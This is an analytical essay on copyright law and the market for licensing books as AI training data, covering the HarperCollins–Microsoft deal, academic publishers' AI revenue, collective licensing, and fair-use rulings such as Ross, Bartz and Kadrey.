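British law is stricter. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets a person with lawful access copy a work for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contracts cannot take this right away. Companies have no equivalent right, and the UK's fair dealing defences cover only listed purposes, such as criticism and news reporting. Even copying a purchased work into another format for private use is unlawful. The government legalised this in 2014, but the High Court struck the change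 down the following year because ministers had not justified leaving copyright owners without compensation. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial mining that would let rights holders opt out, similar to the EU's. Authors and publishers strongly opposed the proposal.

Paper therefore has a legal advantage over e-books mainly in the US. In the EU, a publisher can use the same reservation of rights to block mining of both its paperbacks and its e-books. In the UK, a commercial developer needs a training licence for either format.

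These rules apply mainly where the copying takes place, so a developer can buy used paperbacks in London or Amsterdam and ship them to the United States for scanning. In 2025 Getty Images dropped its claim in London over the training of Stability AI's image generator, for lack of evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The EU has tried to limit this kind of avoidance through its AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. One of the act's recitals extends this to models trained elsewhere, but the duty does not make a scan in the United States an infringement of European copyright.

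## What publishers sell to AI developers, and at what price

A commercial developer in the UK needs a licence to copy a book for training, and one in the United States may prefer a licence to relying on a single trial judge's ruling. Publishers sell these licences but rarely publish the contracts. The best-documented agreement for trade books, the general fiction and non-fiction that bookshops sell, is HarperCollins's, from November 2024. Academic publishers have earned far more from licensing, but their accounts give totals and little detail on terms.

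### The HarperCollins agreement, clause by clause

HarperCollins said that the agreement allowed "limited use of select nonfiction backlist titles" for training. It had promised to keep the customer's name confidential, but Bloomberg identified the customer as Microsoft. According to a Publishers Lunch source, Microsoft wanted the books for an unannounced model and did not plan to generate new books without human authors. The selection may have been broader than HarperCollins described, since Daniel Kibblesmith, the writer who made the offer public, had received it for *Santa's Husband*, a picture book.

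A book was included in the agreement only if its author signed an addendum to the publishing contract. HarperCollins wrote to thousands of authors, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. The terms were the same for everyone. Literary Hub's *HarperCollins is selling their authors' work to AI tech* quotes the message Kibblesmith received, which ruled out individual negotiation and said that several hundred authors had already agreed. He declined. Alice Robb, who covered the story for Bloomberg, received the same offer for her book *Why We Dream*, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*.

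HarperCollins's AI training deal set a fee of $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Some reports, such as Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company amid rising copyright tensions* (2024), gave the price as $2,500, which is only one party's share. HarperCollins agreed to pay authors their share directly instead of setting it against their advances. An advance is money the author receives before publication, and the author gets no further royalties until the book has earned it back. Many books never do, so many authors would otherwise have received nothing from the deal.

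Microsoft also accepted limits on what its system could show users: no more than 200 consecutive words "and/or" 5 per cent of a book's text. For an 80,000-word book, 5 per cent is 4,000 words, or about 13 pages, so the 200-word limit is the stricter of the two. Models usually reproduce less than even that limit allows. Judge Chhabria noted in *Kadrey* that Meta's models would not produce more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book, even when experts tried to extract the text. Famous books are the exception. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that one of Meta's larger models had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. The limit would therefore matter more for a bestseller than for the older non-fiction that HarperCollins offered.

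In the last of the reported terms, Microsoft promised not to take text from pirate websites and to act against infringement. This bars it from paying for a few hundred titles and downloading the rest from a shadow library. Under the reported terms, it could still buy paper books and scan them.

### After the three years

The licence lasts three years, but the reported terms do not cover what happens to a trained model after it expires. Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that nobody can untrain an AI. The only sure way to remove a book's influence is to train the model again without it.

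A mild version of the clause would let Microsoft keep using the models it had already trained but forbid it to train new ones on the books. A strict version would make it withdraw the existing models too. No developer is likely to accept the strict version for $5,000 a title, because the end of one small licence would force it to retire a product trained on trillions of other words. Even under the mild version, the time limit has some value for authors, because developers replace their models often and would need to renew the licence for each new generation.

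The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* also noted that nobody outside the deal knew how the parties had set the fee or what HarperCollins would earn in total. The total is probably modest, since a thousand titles would bring in $5 million, of which the publisher would receive half.

### What academic publishers have earned

Wiley, a US publisher of journals, textbooks and professional books, reports its AI income in the most detail. Its financial year ends on 30 April.

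| Financial year | AI revenue | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $23 million | |
| 2025 | $40 million | $29 million came from Learning, the textbook and professional division |
| 2026 | $49 million | $29 million came in the first quarter alone; $8 million of the year's total was recurring |
| 2027, first half | $40 million | $2 million came from Learning |

*Wiley Reports Solid Growth in Second Quarter* (Albanese, 2026) reports that Wiley now expects $60 million in AI income for the full 2027 financial year. This income is uneven. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025* (2025) describes a single $18 million agreement with a third technology company. Wiley counted half of it in one financial year and half in the next, according to MarketBeat's *John Wiley & Sons Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, Wiley earned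 nearly three-quarters as much from AI as in the whole previous year, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025).

Wiley's total AI revenue has kept rising, but its AI income from books has not. Its Learning segment supplied nearly three-quarters of AI revenue in the 2025 financial year but only 5 per cent in the first half of 2027. The segment's licensing revenue was $14 million in the first half of 2026. Book income may have stopped growing because a developer needs to license a backlist only once, and few companies train large models. In June 2026 Wiley had four customers licensing content for training, most of them repeat buyers. Research journals are easier to sell again because new articles appear every day.

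Taylor & Francis, the academic publisher owned by the British group Informa, also earned more than $75 million in 2024 by giving several AI companies access to archive content for training, according to Informa's *Group Chief Executive's review*. The company did not expect to repeat that in 2025. Informa (2025) reported that data licensing still helped to lift underlying growth to 11.9 per cent in the first half of that year, against 3 to 4 per cent without it. Over the full year, Taylor & Francis's revenue fell by 2.1 per cent to £670.8 million, but rose by 3.6 per cent excluding the data contracts, according to Sharecast News' *Informa flags further growth after outstanding year*. Informa now calls these contracts "non-recurring" and leaves them out of its headline growth figure for the first half of 2026 (Informa, 2026).

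The British publisher Bloomsbury announced its first AI licence in July 2025, for academic titles whose authors had opted in. Its academic and professional revenue rose by 29 per cent to £107.7 million in the year to February 2026, and profit before tax and certain one-off costs doubled to £25 million. Bloomsbury's *Audited Preliminary Results for the year ended 28 February 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to AI licensing. Print, digital and rights sales also changed, so the £24.4 million increase does not measure licence income alone. The licence is non-exclusive, so Bloomsbury can sell the same titles to other developers, and its managers expect the income to recur, according to MarketBeat (2025). That would depend on finding new customers or selling new books to existing ones, which Taylor & Francis did not manage to the same degree in 2025.

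Bloomsbury also publishes Harry Potter and Sarah J. Maas's fantasy novels, but its agreement covered only its academic list. The AI income that Wiley and Informa reported for 2025 and 2026 also came from academic and professional publishing. None of these results gives a price for a popular novel, and the HarperCollins fee, now two years old, was for non-fiction.

### Paying to train and paying to look things up

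Wiley's rising total includes a second product, retrieval, in which a publisher's text stays in a database. When a user asks a question, software searches the database and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This does not train the model, so its weights do not change. Once the publisher ends access, the system can no longer use the text, so an expiry date works much as it does for a library e-book.

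Companies pay for retrieval by the year. In June 2026 Wiley had 19 corporate customers for what it calls knowledge feeds, up from 10 a quarter earlier, according to its *Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Twelve were in life sciences, including seven of the ten largest drug companies. A typical contract costs at least $100,000 a year for one collection of material in one department. Wiley's recurring AI revenue grew from about $1 million to $8 million in a year, and the company expected it to double or triple the next year. *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026), its results announcement, names OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, among its main partners. Anthropic also has a partnership with Wiley for Claude for Life Sciences.

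A retrieval contract suits a drug company that needs to find and cite the latest trial results, but it would not help a developer build a training set. "AI revenue" in a publisher's accounts can include both retrieval and training licences, so an increase does not necessarily mean that developers are paying more to train on books.

### Agents, marketplaces and collective licences

A developer that wants books from hundreds of publishers can deal with an intermediary, such as Wiley's Nexus service, which licenses other publishers' content. In June 2026 Nexus had 41 publishers with nearly 100,000 books between them, as well as journals and videos. It had brought in $19 million in licensing revenue over the financial year. By December, 72 publishers were using Wiley's AI infrastructure to license their content.

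Ingram, the largest American book wholesaler, offers a similar service for e-books. Ingram's *AI Content Licensing* describes a catalogue that publishers opt into and Ingram offers to selected technology companies, for training or for use when a model answers questions. This is the closest thing to wholesale e-book licensing for AI. It avoids the problems of buying from the Kindle store because the publisher has agreed to the use and there is no retail contract or digital lock. Ingram also promises publishers revenue from "both physical books and digital assets", but it describes the opt-in only for digital ones. A wholesaler needs no special permission to sell a paper book to an AI company.

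Created by Humans is a platform on which authors can license their own books for AI uses. The Authors Guild announced a partnership with it, and the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, joined its advisory board, according to The Romance Studio's *Authors Guild Joins Forces with Created by Humans to Protect Writers' Rights*. Veltman (2025), in *New AI licensing platform aims to help authors keep control*, named Walter Isaacson, James Patterson, Susan Orlean and Viet Thanh Nguyen among the authors who supported the public launch. Their support is useful publicity, but a developer needs a large catalogue, and a platform that signs up authors one at a time will take years to build one.

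Collective licensing organisations already have large catalogues. They sell one blanket licence covering the works of many rights holders and divide the fees among them. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses text to American businesses, added AI rights to its annual corporate licence in July 2024. The added rights let a company's staff use licensed works with AI systems inside the company, but they do not let a developer build a model for the public. In March 2025 the Center announced a separate licence for training AI systems that people outside the company will use. The following month the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was developing a training licence with the bodies that represent British authors and publishers. It intended the licence mainly for rights holders who cannot negotiate directly with an AI company.

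Any voluntary scheme leaves out books whose owners have not joined. The Nordic countries partly solve this with extended collective licensing. Once an organisation represents enough rights holders of a certain kind, the law lets its licence cover the others too, unless they opt out. This would reach many out-of-print books whose owners a developer could never find. The United States has no such system, and in 2025 the Copyright Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention.

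### Who owns the right to license training

An intermediary can license a book for AI training only with permission from whoever holds the training right. A typical trade contract lets the publisher issue the book in print, electronic and often audio form, and license others to make translations, abridgements and similar works. It usually reserves all other rights to the author. In *AI Licensing for Authors*, the Authors Guild argues that training is not publishing in any form, so the right stays with the author. Some publishers have argued that a clause on "other digital" or "other electronic" rights lets them license training. The Guild rejects this reading and adds that such clauses typically require the publisher to consult the author or get the author's approval.

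Courts have decided similar disputes over e-books on the wording of each contract. In 2001 a New York judge refused to stop RosettaBooks from selling e-books of novels that Random House had published, because the old contracts gave Random House only the right to publish them "in book form". In 2014 another New York judge ruled for HarperCollins over the children's novel *Julie of the Wolves*, because its 1971 contract covered computer and electronic means, including those not yet invented. That contract also required the author's consent before the publisher could license such uses. A publisher with a similar contract could argue that it covers training, but would still need the author's consent.

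HarperCollins's conduct supports the Guild's position, because it asked each author to sign a separate addendum and so treated training as something outside the original contract. Agents told Publishers Weekly that the addendum applied only to this deal and did not create a new right for future ones. Regina Brooks, president of the Association of American Literary Agents, likewise says in Publishers Weekly's *Book Biz to Big Tech* (2025) that authors keep any rights they have not specifically granted.

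Academic authors are in a weaker position because many sign over their entire copyright. Their publisher can then license training without asking them, although the Guild calls this unethical. The Bookseller reported concerns that the deals made by Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press gave authors no chance to opt out. Cambridge University Press asked 20,000 authors for permission. Copyright ownership probably helps to explain why academic publishers sold licences earlier and in larger numbers, since a press that owns the copyright in its whole backlist can license it in one transaction. HarperCollins had to write to its authors and wait for replies.

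### How to divide the fee

The Authors Guild welcomed the HarperCollins agreement but objected to the equal split. It argued that the publisher was acting as an agent and should receive an agent's commission, plus a payment for preparing the files. The Guild thinks authors should get 75 to 85 per cent in most deals, which would be $3,750 to $4,250 of the $5,000 HarperCollins fee instead of $2,500. Some academic presses have offered authors only 25 per cent.

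The publisher's share is easier to justify when the publisher does more of the work. HarperCollins found the customer, negotiated the limits on output and approached thousands of authors, and the Guild acknowledged the time this took. An author with one older book would be unlikely to get a meeting with Microsoft. But much of this work does not increase with the fee. If the price of a title rose from $5,000 to $20,000, an equal split would give the publisher four times as much for about the same work.

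Literary agents worry more about precedent. The Association of American Literary Agents reminded its members that the first e-book royalty quickly became the industry standard, and told them to think carefully about what a publisher deserves for administering AI rights. Rasenberger said HarperCollins had agreed that the deal was a one-off and set no precedent for later contracts. An equal split could still become customary if other publishers copy it.

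### Publishers that held back

As of November 2024, none of the other four large trade publishers had announced a licence for its books. Simon & Schuster told Publishers Weekly that it was not in talks. Hachette had licensed nothing but was following developments, and said it would consult authors and agents closely before licensing any books. Penguin Random House said it had nothing to share, and Macmillan did not respond.

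These statements explain little, but the objections to the HarperCollins deal suggest several reasons for waiting. One is that a deal could upset authors. Gottlieb said that most of his authors were uneasy with the terms, partly because they did not know who the buyer was. A publisher depends on its authors for future books, and $2,500 a title is not worth a quarrel with those who sell best. Kibblesmith called the offer "abominable", and most of the comments on his post were similarly harsh.

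What publishers can charge also depends on the courts. A publisher that waited can charge more if judges rule against unlicensed training, but may be unable to sell licences if they allow it. Penguin Random House, which had just begun printing its notice against AI training, seems to be preparing for the first outcome. HarperCollins's approach protects it somewhat against the second. Rasenberger wanted licensing to become normal before the courts could treat training as fair use, and the Authors Guild's *AI Licensing* argues that a licensing system would also let authors refuse altogether.

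Some publishers and authors would not license their books for AI training at any price, because a model trained on their work might compete with them. The HarperCollins deal limits how much a model can copy from a book, but the model could still write a rival guide to the same subject without repeating 200 words of the original.

### What books add to a model

A fair price depends partly on how much training on books improves a model. Researchers usually measure this with an ablation, in which they train the same model twice, with and without one kind of data, and compare the scores, as *Stacked from One* did with Books3. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each on different selections of data and found that books and varied web text were among the most useful sources.

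*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of how copyrighted books affect language models. The National Library of Norway and Norwegian universities trained Norwegian-language models on a base collection, with and without newspapers and books that publishers control, and tested them on a wide range of tasks. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the results, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The paper suggests that findings like these could help to design a scheme for paying authors.

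The result for fiction calls for some caution. Most tests of language models measure factual knowledge, reading comprehension and grammar, and few measure the quality of plot or dialogue. Anthropic valued books for the quality of the writing, which such tests measure poorly. Norwegian also has much less text on the web than English, so copyrighted books probably matter more for Norwegian models. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than those that companies now sell. Still, the result is consistent with HarperCollins's customer asking for non-fiction.

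*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested finished commercial models on 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, by removing a character's name from a passage and asking the model to fill it in. The models did better on books that were in Books3, and the paper used the pattern of publication years in the collection to check that inclusion was the cause. The effect was larger for less popular books, plausibly because a model can learn about a bestseller from reviews, summaries and quotations across the web, but may have no source for an obscure book except its text. The test measures knowledge of particular books, not general ability, but it suggests that a flat fee may be too high for famous titles and too low for obscure ones.

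Models can also do fairly well without unlicensed books. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. These performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. Both Llama models were old by then, so the comparison does not show that open text would be enough for a leading model. Open text does give developers an alternative when they negotiate with publishers.

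### One book or a whole library

In *Kadrey*, Meta argued against paying for the plaintiffs' books on the ground that none had economic value as training data on its own. Its expert estimated that a single book changed a model's score on standard tests by less than 0.06 per cent, which Meta called "a meaningless change no different from noise". Yet an internal Meta document from the same case described Library Genesis as essential for matching the best scores on standard tests.

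The estimate of 0.06 per cent per book shows that standard tests cannot detect the effect of one book among millions of documents, but not that a large collection is worthless. The figure cannot be a true gain that adds up across books, because 100,000 books would then improve a score by 6,000 per cent.

An invented example shows how much this matters for the price. Suppose the value to a developer of a collection of *n* books is

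V(n) = $1 billion × n / (n + 50,000)

The first books in a training collection add the most value, and each later one adds less because the model has already learned much of what it contains. A collection of 450,000 books is worth $900 million, or $2,000 a book on average, but adding one more book raises its value by only about $200. A developer that negotiates with one author at a time can truthfully tell each one that leaving out their book would cost it only about $200. If all the owners bargain together and threaten to withhold everything, they can ask for up to $2,000 a book.

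This is the authors' economic case for collective licences. It also shows why Meta's estimate, even if correct, does not settle what a fair price would be. The law does not provide a single answer either. A price based on the value of one additional book would pay authors almost nothing, even though the books are valuable as a collection. A price based on the average value per book would require the owners to act together, which can raise problems under competition law.

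Real prices vary at least as widely as those in the example. Nexus earned about $190 for each book in its catalogue in the 2026 financial year. That figure is rough because some of the money came from journals and videos, and some titles may not have been licensed. The *Bartz* settlement came to about $3,000 a work, but that was for past piracy. HarperCollins charged $5,000 a title, about 150 times what a developer would pay to buy and scan a paper copy.

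The HarperCollins fee, $5,000 per title for three years, is the hardest to apply more widely. At that rate, 500 titles cost $2.5 million, which a company like Microsoft might spend to get clean files, good publicity or experience with licensing. Licensing 200,000 titles, about the number in Books3, would cost $1 billion, and a million titles would cost $5 billion. Wiley's customers pay millions of dollars for large academic collections, but each agreement covers many titles, and the price per book is probably much lower than $5,000.

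## Does a market for training licences weaken the fair-use defence?

A publisher that sells training licences may gain an argument against fair use. The fourth fair-use factor concerns the market for a work, so the publisher can argue that a developer who trained without a licence deprived it of income. If courts accept this, each licence sold makes unlicensed training harder for other developers to defend, even when they train on paperbacks they bought and scanned. Judges Alsup and Chhabria rejected the argument in June 2025, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. A federal appeals court seems to have accepted a version of it in September 2026, in a case about legal research.

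### Why lost fees are a circular kind of harm

Suppose an author would license a novel for training at $2,000, and a developer trains on it without paying. The author has lost $2,000 only if the developer needed permission, and the developer needed permission only if the training was not fair use. But the court is considering the author's loss to decide whether the training was fair use, so counting the unpaid fee as a loss assumes the answer. The same reasoning would defeat the fair-use defence of a critic who quotes a paragraph in a review, because an author could always set a price for the paragraph and call the unpaid price a loss.

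If people read a pirated copy of a novel instead of buying it, the author earns less from sales, whatever a court later decides about fair use.

Ignoring licence fees altogether is also a mistake. Suppose twenty developers pay $2,000 each for the novel, and then one of them stops paying. The author's income has measurably fallen. If courts disregard that loss, the other nineteen have no reason to keep paying either, and the market disappears.

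### Photocopies at Texaco

The Second Circuit looked for a middle position in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Texaco employed several hundred research scientists, who photocopied journal articles for their files. To keep the trial manageable, the parties examined the files of one scientist picked at random, who had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Publishers did not normally sell single articles, and there was little evidence that Texaco would have bought many more subscriptions. But the Copyright Clearance Center already sold companies licences to photocopy, and Texaco could have bought one.

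The majority recognised the circularity and ruled that lost licence fees count only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". An unpaid use is less fair when there is a ready way to pay for it than when there is none, but whether the user could have paid cannot settle the case alone. The majority found that the fourth factor weighed against Texaco, mainly because of the lost licence fees.

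Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He thought the licensing system was still too cumbersome to count as a proper market, and that it would become one only if courts first rejected Texaco's fair-use defence. His objection is stronger for books and AI, because the photocopying licence had existed for years before the ruling, while HarperCollins announced the first well-known training licence for trade books in November 2024, when the lawsuits over training were already under way.

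Training licences are not a traditional market. Whether they are "likely to be developed" depends on the kind of book. Wiley already has repeat customers for training licences, so a court could easily find a market for academic books. The evidence for popular novels is much weaker. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, dealt with a similar problem in *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), a case about book excerpts that Georgia State University had posted for its students. It accepted that a court could check title by title whether the publisher offered a digital licence, and could treat the lack of one as a sign that the publisher expected little income from that use.

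Later cases limited *Texaco*, in which the copies served the same purpose as the originals. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had reproduced concert posters at small size in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree a price with the owner. The Second Circuit held that copyright owners cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use simply by offering to license it. In 2014 it applied the same rule to university libraries that had made scanned books searchable. So if training is transformative, *Texaco* may not help authors even where developers regularly pay for licences.

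### How judges and the Copyright Office have treated training fees

| Decision | Evidence of a licensing market | Do lost fees count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, trial court (February 2025) | A potential market for data to train legal AI | Yes |
| Copyright Office report (May 2025, not binding) | Varies with the type of work | Yes, where licences are available or likely to be |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) | The judge assumed that one could develop | No |
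| *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025) | The parties disagreed about whether one existed | No |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Third Circuit (September 2026) | A market that was "rapidly developing" | Yes |

Judge Alsup wrote that even if a market for training licences did develop, the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. Judge Chhabria excluded fees for a transformative use from the fourth factor, because counting them would make that factor favour the copyright owner in every case. He therefore did not need to choose between the plaintiffs' and Meta's conflicting expert evidence about whether a market existed.

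This avoids the circular reasoning, but it makes the treatment of lost fees depend entirely on the first factor. Once a judge has found training transformative, evidence of actual licences cannot change the result, however many the publisher has sold.

Judge Chhabria thought authors still had a possible remedy. He was more interested in market dilution, in which a model trained on books can produce so many competing books that people buy fewer of the originals. This harm is not circular, because it consists of lost sales. He expected it to vary by genre, with ordinary romance or spy novels more exposed than the work of famous authors. But since Meta's use was highly transformative, the authors had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI copyright suits. They had offered almost no evidence of dilution, so Meta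 won.

The Copyright Office came closest to applying *Texaco* as written. In its report, the Office said that the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed training where licensing markets can meet developers' needs. Where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour fair use. Under this approach, a developer would find it harder to defend scanning a textbook that Wiley offers for training than an out-of-print thriller whose copyright owner nobody can find. The Office also accepted dilution as a type of harm but acknowledged that this was uncharted territory.

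The Office's approach fits the economics best, since it protects income that publishers actually earn and does not penalise developers for failing to buy something nobody sells. But it also lets publishers improve their legal position by offering licences. Courtney Batliner, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, suggests in *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (2026) that copyright owners build licensing programmes and document how AI output displaces their work. A court following the Office would have to distinguish licences that developers buy from a price list that a publisher posted to help its lawsuit.

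### The Third Circuit's ruling on Ross

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built an AI search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the established service, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the February 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase, as training material. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from judgments, and the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes.

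Judge Stephanos Bibas at first wanted a jury to decide whether Ross's copying was fair, but in 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, reproduces the passage in which Judge Bibas called data for training legal AI an "obvious" potential market for the headnotes. Judge Bibas wrote that it made no difference whether Thomson Reuters had used them that way itself, since "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, criticised the opinion for barely engaging with the relevant cases, but thought the finding on market harm might be reasonable on these facts because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*).

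The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her opinion, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, emphasises that Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had charged similar prices to Westlaw and advertised against it, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

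*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court found a "rapidly developing" market for headnotes as AI training text and held that the lack of licences to outsiders did not disprove that market's existence. The article is a weak source, because it wrongly states that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz* and its headline turns one consideration among several into a general rule. Still, if the quotation is accurate, an appeals court has taken into account a training market in which the owner had refused to sell licences. Book publishers could offer stronger evidence of a market, because some of them have paying customers.

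The ruling is less useful to authors in other respects. Ross's program returned passages from existing judgments rather than writing new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case. Thomson Reuters also trained its own search tool on the headnotes, so the court protected a training value that the owner was already using, which few novelists are doing with their books. The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, where most of the suits over books are pending.

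Evidence of harm seems to have mattered a lot to the Third Circuit. In April 2026 it found that UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards incorporated into building codes, was likely to succeed on fair use despite copying them word for word. According to Sterne Kessler, a law firm that followed the argument in *Ross*, the *UpCodes* ruling depended on the standards' owner failing to prove that the site had taken its market, while Thomson Reuters appeared better placed to show concrete harm.

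### The New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next important decision may come from the federal court in Manhattan, which is handling a group of suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. That court must follow Second Circuit precedent, so it has to reconcile *Texaco* with the later cases on transformative use.

Matthew Sag proposed a brief to the court in October 2026 as an outside expert supporting fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. He also argues that licences bought to gain access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not establish a wider market.

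Access explains some contracts, because a company that pays for a publisher's private database is buying something it could not otherwise get. But access explains much less of the price of books. Microsoft paid HarperCollins far more per title than buying and scanning a paper copy would have cost, so it must have been paying mostly for something besides the text.

A developer that buys a training licence may be paying to avoid a lawsuit. But almost every licence for a legally disputed use is partly a payment for legal safety, because the buyer is unsure whether it needs permission. If courts exclude all such licences as evidence of a market, they will have hardly any left to count until judges have settled the question, when the evidence will no longer be useful. This is close to the position Judge Jacobs described in his *Texaco* dissent, except that here it would permanently favour developers.

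The argument about scale is stronger for web pages, which have millions of owners, than for books. But even if two or three of the five largest trade publishers agreed to license their books, a developer would still have no way to license most out-of-print titles.

### Why Meta stopped trying to license books

Meta's decision in 2023 to stop licensing books is the best evidence that developers consider these legal effects when deciding whether to pay. The plaintiffs in two lawsuits have described the decision, but their allegations need to be separated from what documents and testimony show.

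In the newer lawsuit, filed in New York on 5 May 2026, Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accuse Meta of torrenting millions of pirated books and articles, more than 267 terabytes, to train its Llama models. By their account, Meta briefly considered deals with major publishers after the first Llama model, and staff discussed a licensing budget of up to $200 million. They say the choice between licensing and piracy was escalated to Zuckerberg in April 2023, and that Meta's business development team was then told orally to stop its licensing work. The complaint explains this with a Meta employee's remark, quoted in Michigan Public's *Scott Turow's latest real-life legal thriller* (2026), an NPR report, that if the company licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use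 strategy".

Evidence outside the complaint supports some of this. The employee's remark comes from an internal message that became public in *Kadrey* in 2025. According to another internal document from that case, Meta's AI team had approval to use Library Genesis after an escalation to "MZ". Meta does not dispute that in early April 2023 it paused its efforts to license books. The spoken instruction, and above all the claim that the fair-use strategy was the reason for it, remain allegations.

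Meta has given a different reason for the pause. The manager responsible for its AI partnerships testified in *Kadrey* that many publishers had not replied to the company, and that most fiction publishers it spoke to said they did not hold the rights. Negotiating with their authors one by one would have taken Meta a long time. This is plausible, since HarperCollins later had to ask each author for permission. Meta later argued in *Kadrey* that licensing options did not exist, and the Association of American Publishers filed a brief disputing that, as Publishers Weekly (2025) reported.

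The two explanations are compatible, since slow talks would have made licensing unattractive and the legal risk would have been another reason to stop pursuing it. One employee's message shows that the idea was circulating at Meta, but not that Zuckerberg acted on it. Both sides will probably present evidence on this, because damages are higher for wilful infringement. Batliner thinks the allegations about Zuckerberg are partly an attempt to prove wilfulness.

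Michigan Public reported that Meta responded publicly to the complaint by saying that judges were right to accept fair use as a possible defence for AI training and that it will fight the suit aggressively. Meta has not accepted the publishers' account of why the talks ended.

The suit has since moved to California. On 22 October 2026 Judge Chhabria ruled that it was related to *Kadrey*, so he is likely to take it over, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026). He has set the first Meta trial for 3 May 2027. The publishers claim that Meta bypassed an existing licensing market, but he has already held that lost training fees do not count. Their other allegation, that Llama writes substitute textbook chapters, study guides and journal articles, is closer to the proof of dilution he invited. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked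 him in June 2026 to authorise an appeal against his ruling, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). An appeal could let the Ninth Circuit decide whether lost training fees matter.

### What the first licence costs

The Meta employee's reasoning can be written as a sum. If *L* is the price of one licence, *q* is the amount by which buying it lowers the chance of winning on fair use, and *D* is what the developer would owe if it lost, then

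cost of the first licence = L + q × D

The second term can be far larger than the first. If a developer has trained on 200,000 books and would owe $3,000 for each, about what Anthropic paid per work in the *Bartz* settlement, *D* is $600 million. A $1,000 licence that lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point then has a real cost of a little over $6 million. Even a reduction of 0.001 percentage points would cost $6,000, six times the price of the licence.

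A comparison of three strategies can use the same invented figures. It assumes that the developer has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it licenses nothing and a 65 per cent chance if it licenses only some books. It also assumes that the developer could license everything for $1,000 a title, or $200 million in total, which is the top of the budget that Meta's staff allegedly discussed.

| Strategy | Licence fees | Chance of losing | Expected damages | Total |
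|---|---|---|---|---|
| License nothing | $0 | 30% | $180 million | $180 million |
| License 500 books | $0.5 million | 35% | $209.5 million | $210 million |
| License all 200,000 | $200 million | None | $0 | $200 million |

Licensing a few books is the worst choice here. The fees are almost nothing, but the licences reduce the damages only slightly and weaken the defence for the other 199,500 titles. Licensing everything becomes the cheapest choice once the developer's chance of winning without licences falls below two-thirds, so a developer with a confident legal team would license nothing. A worried developer would want to license everything but in practice could not, because many owners are impossible to find or unwilling to sell. This also pushes developers towards licensing nothing.

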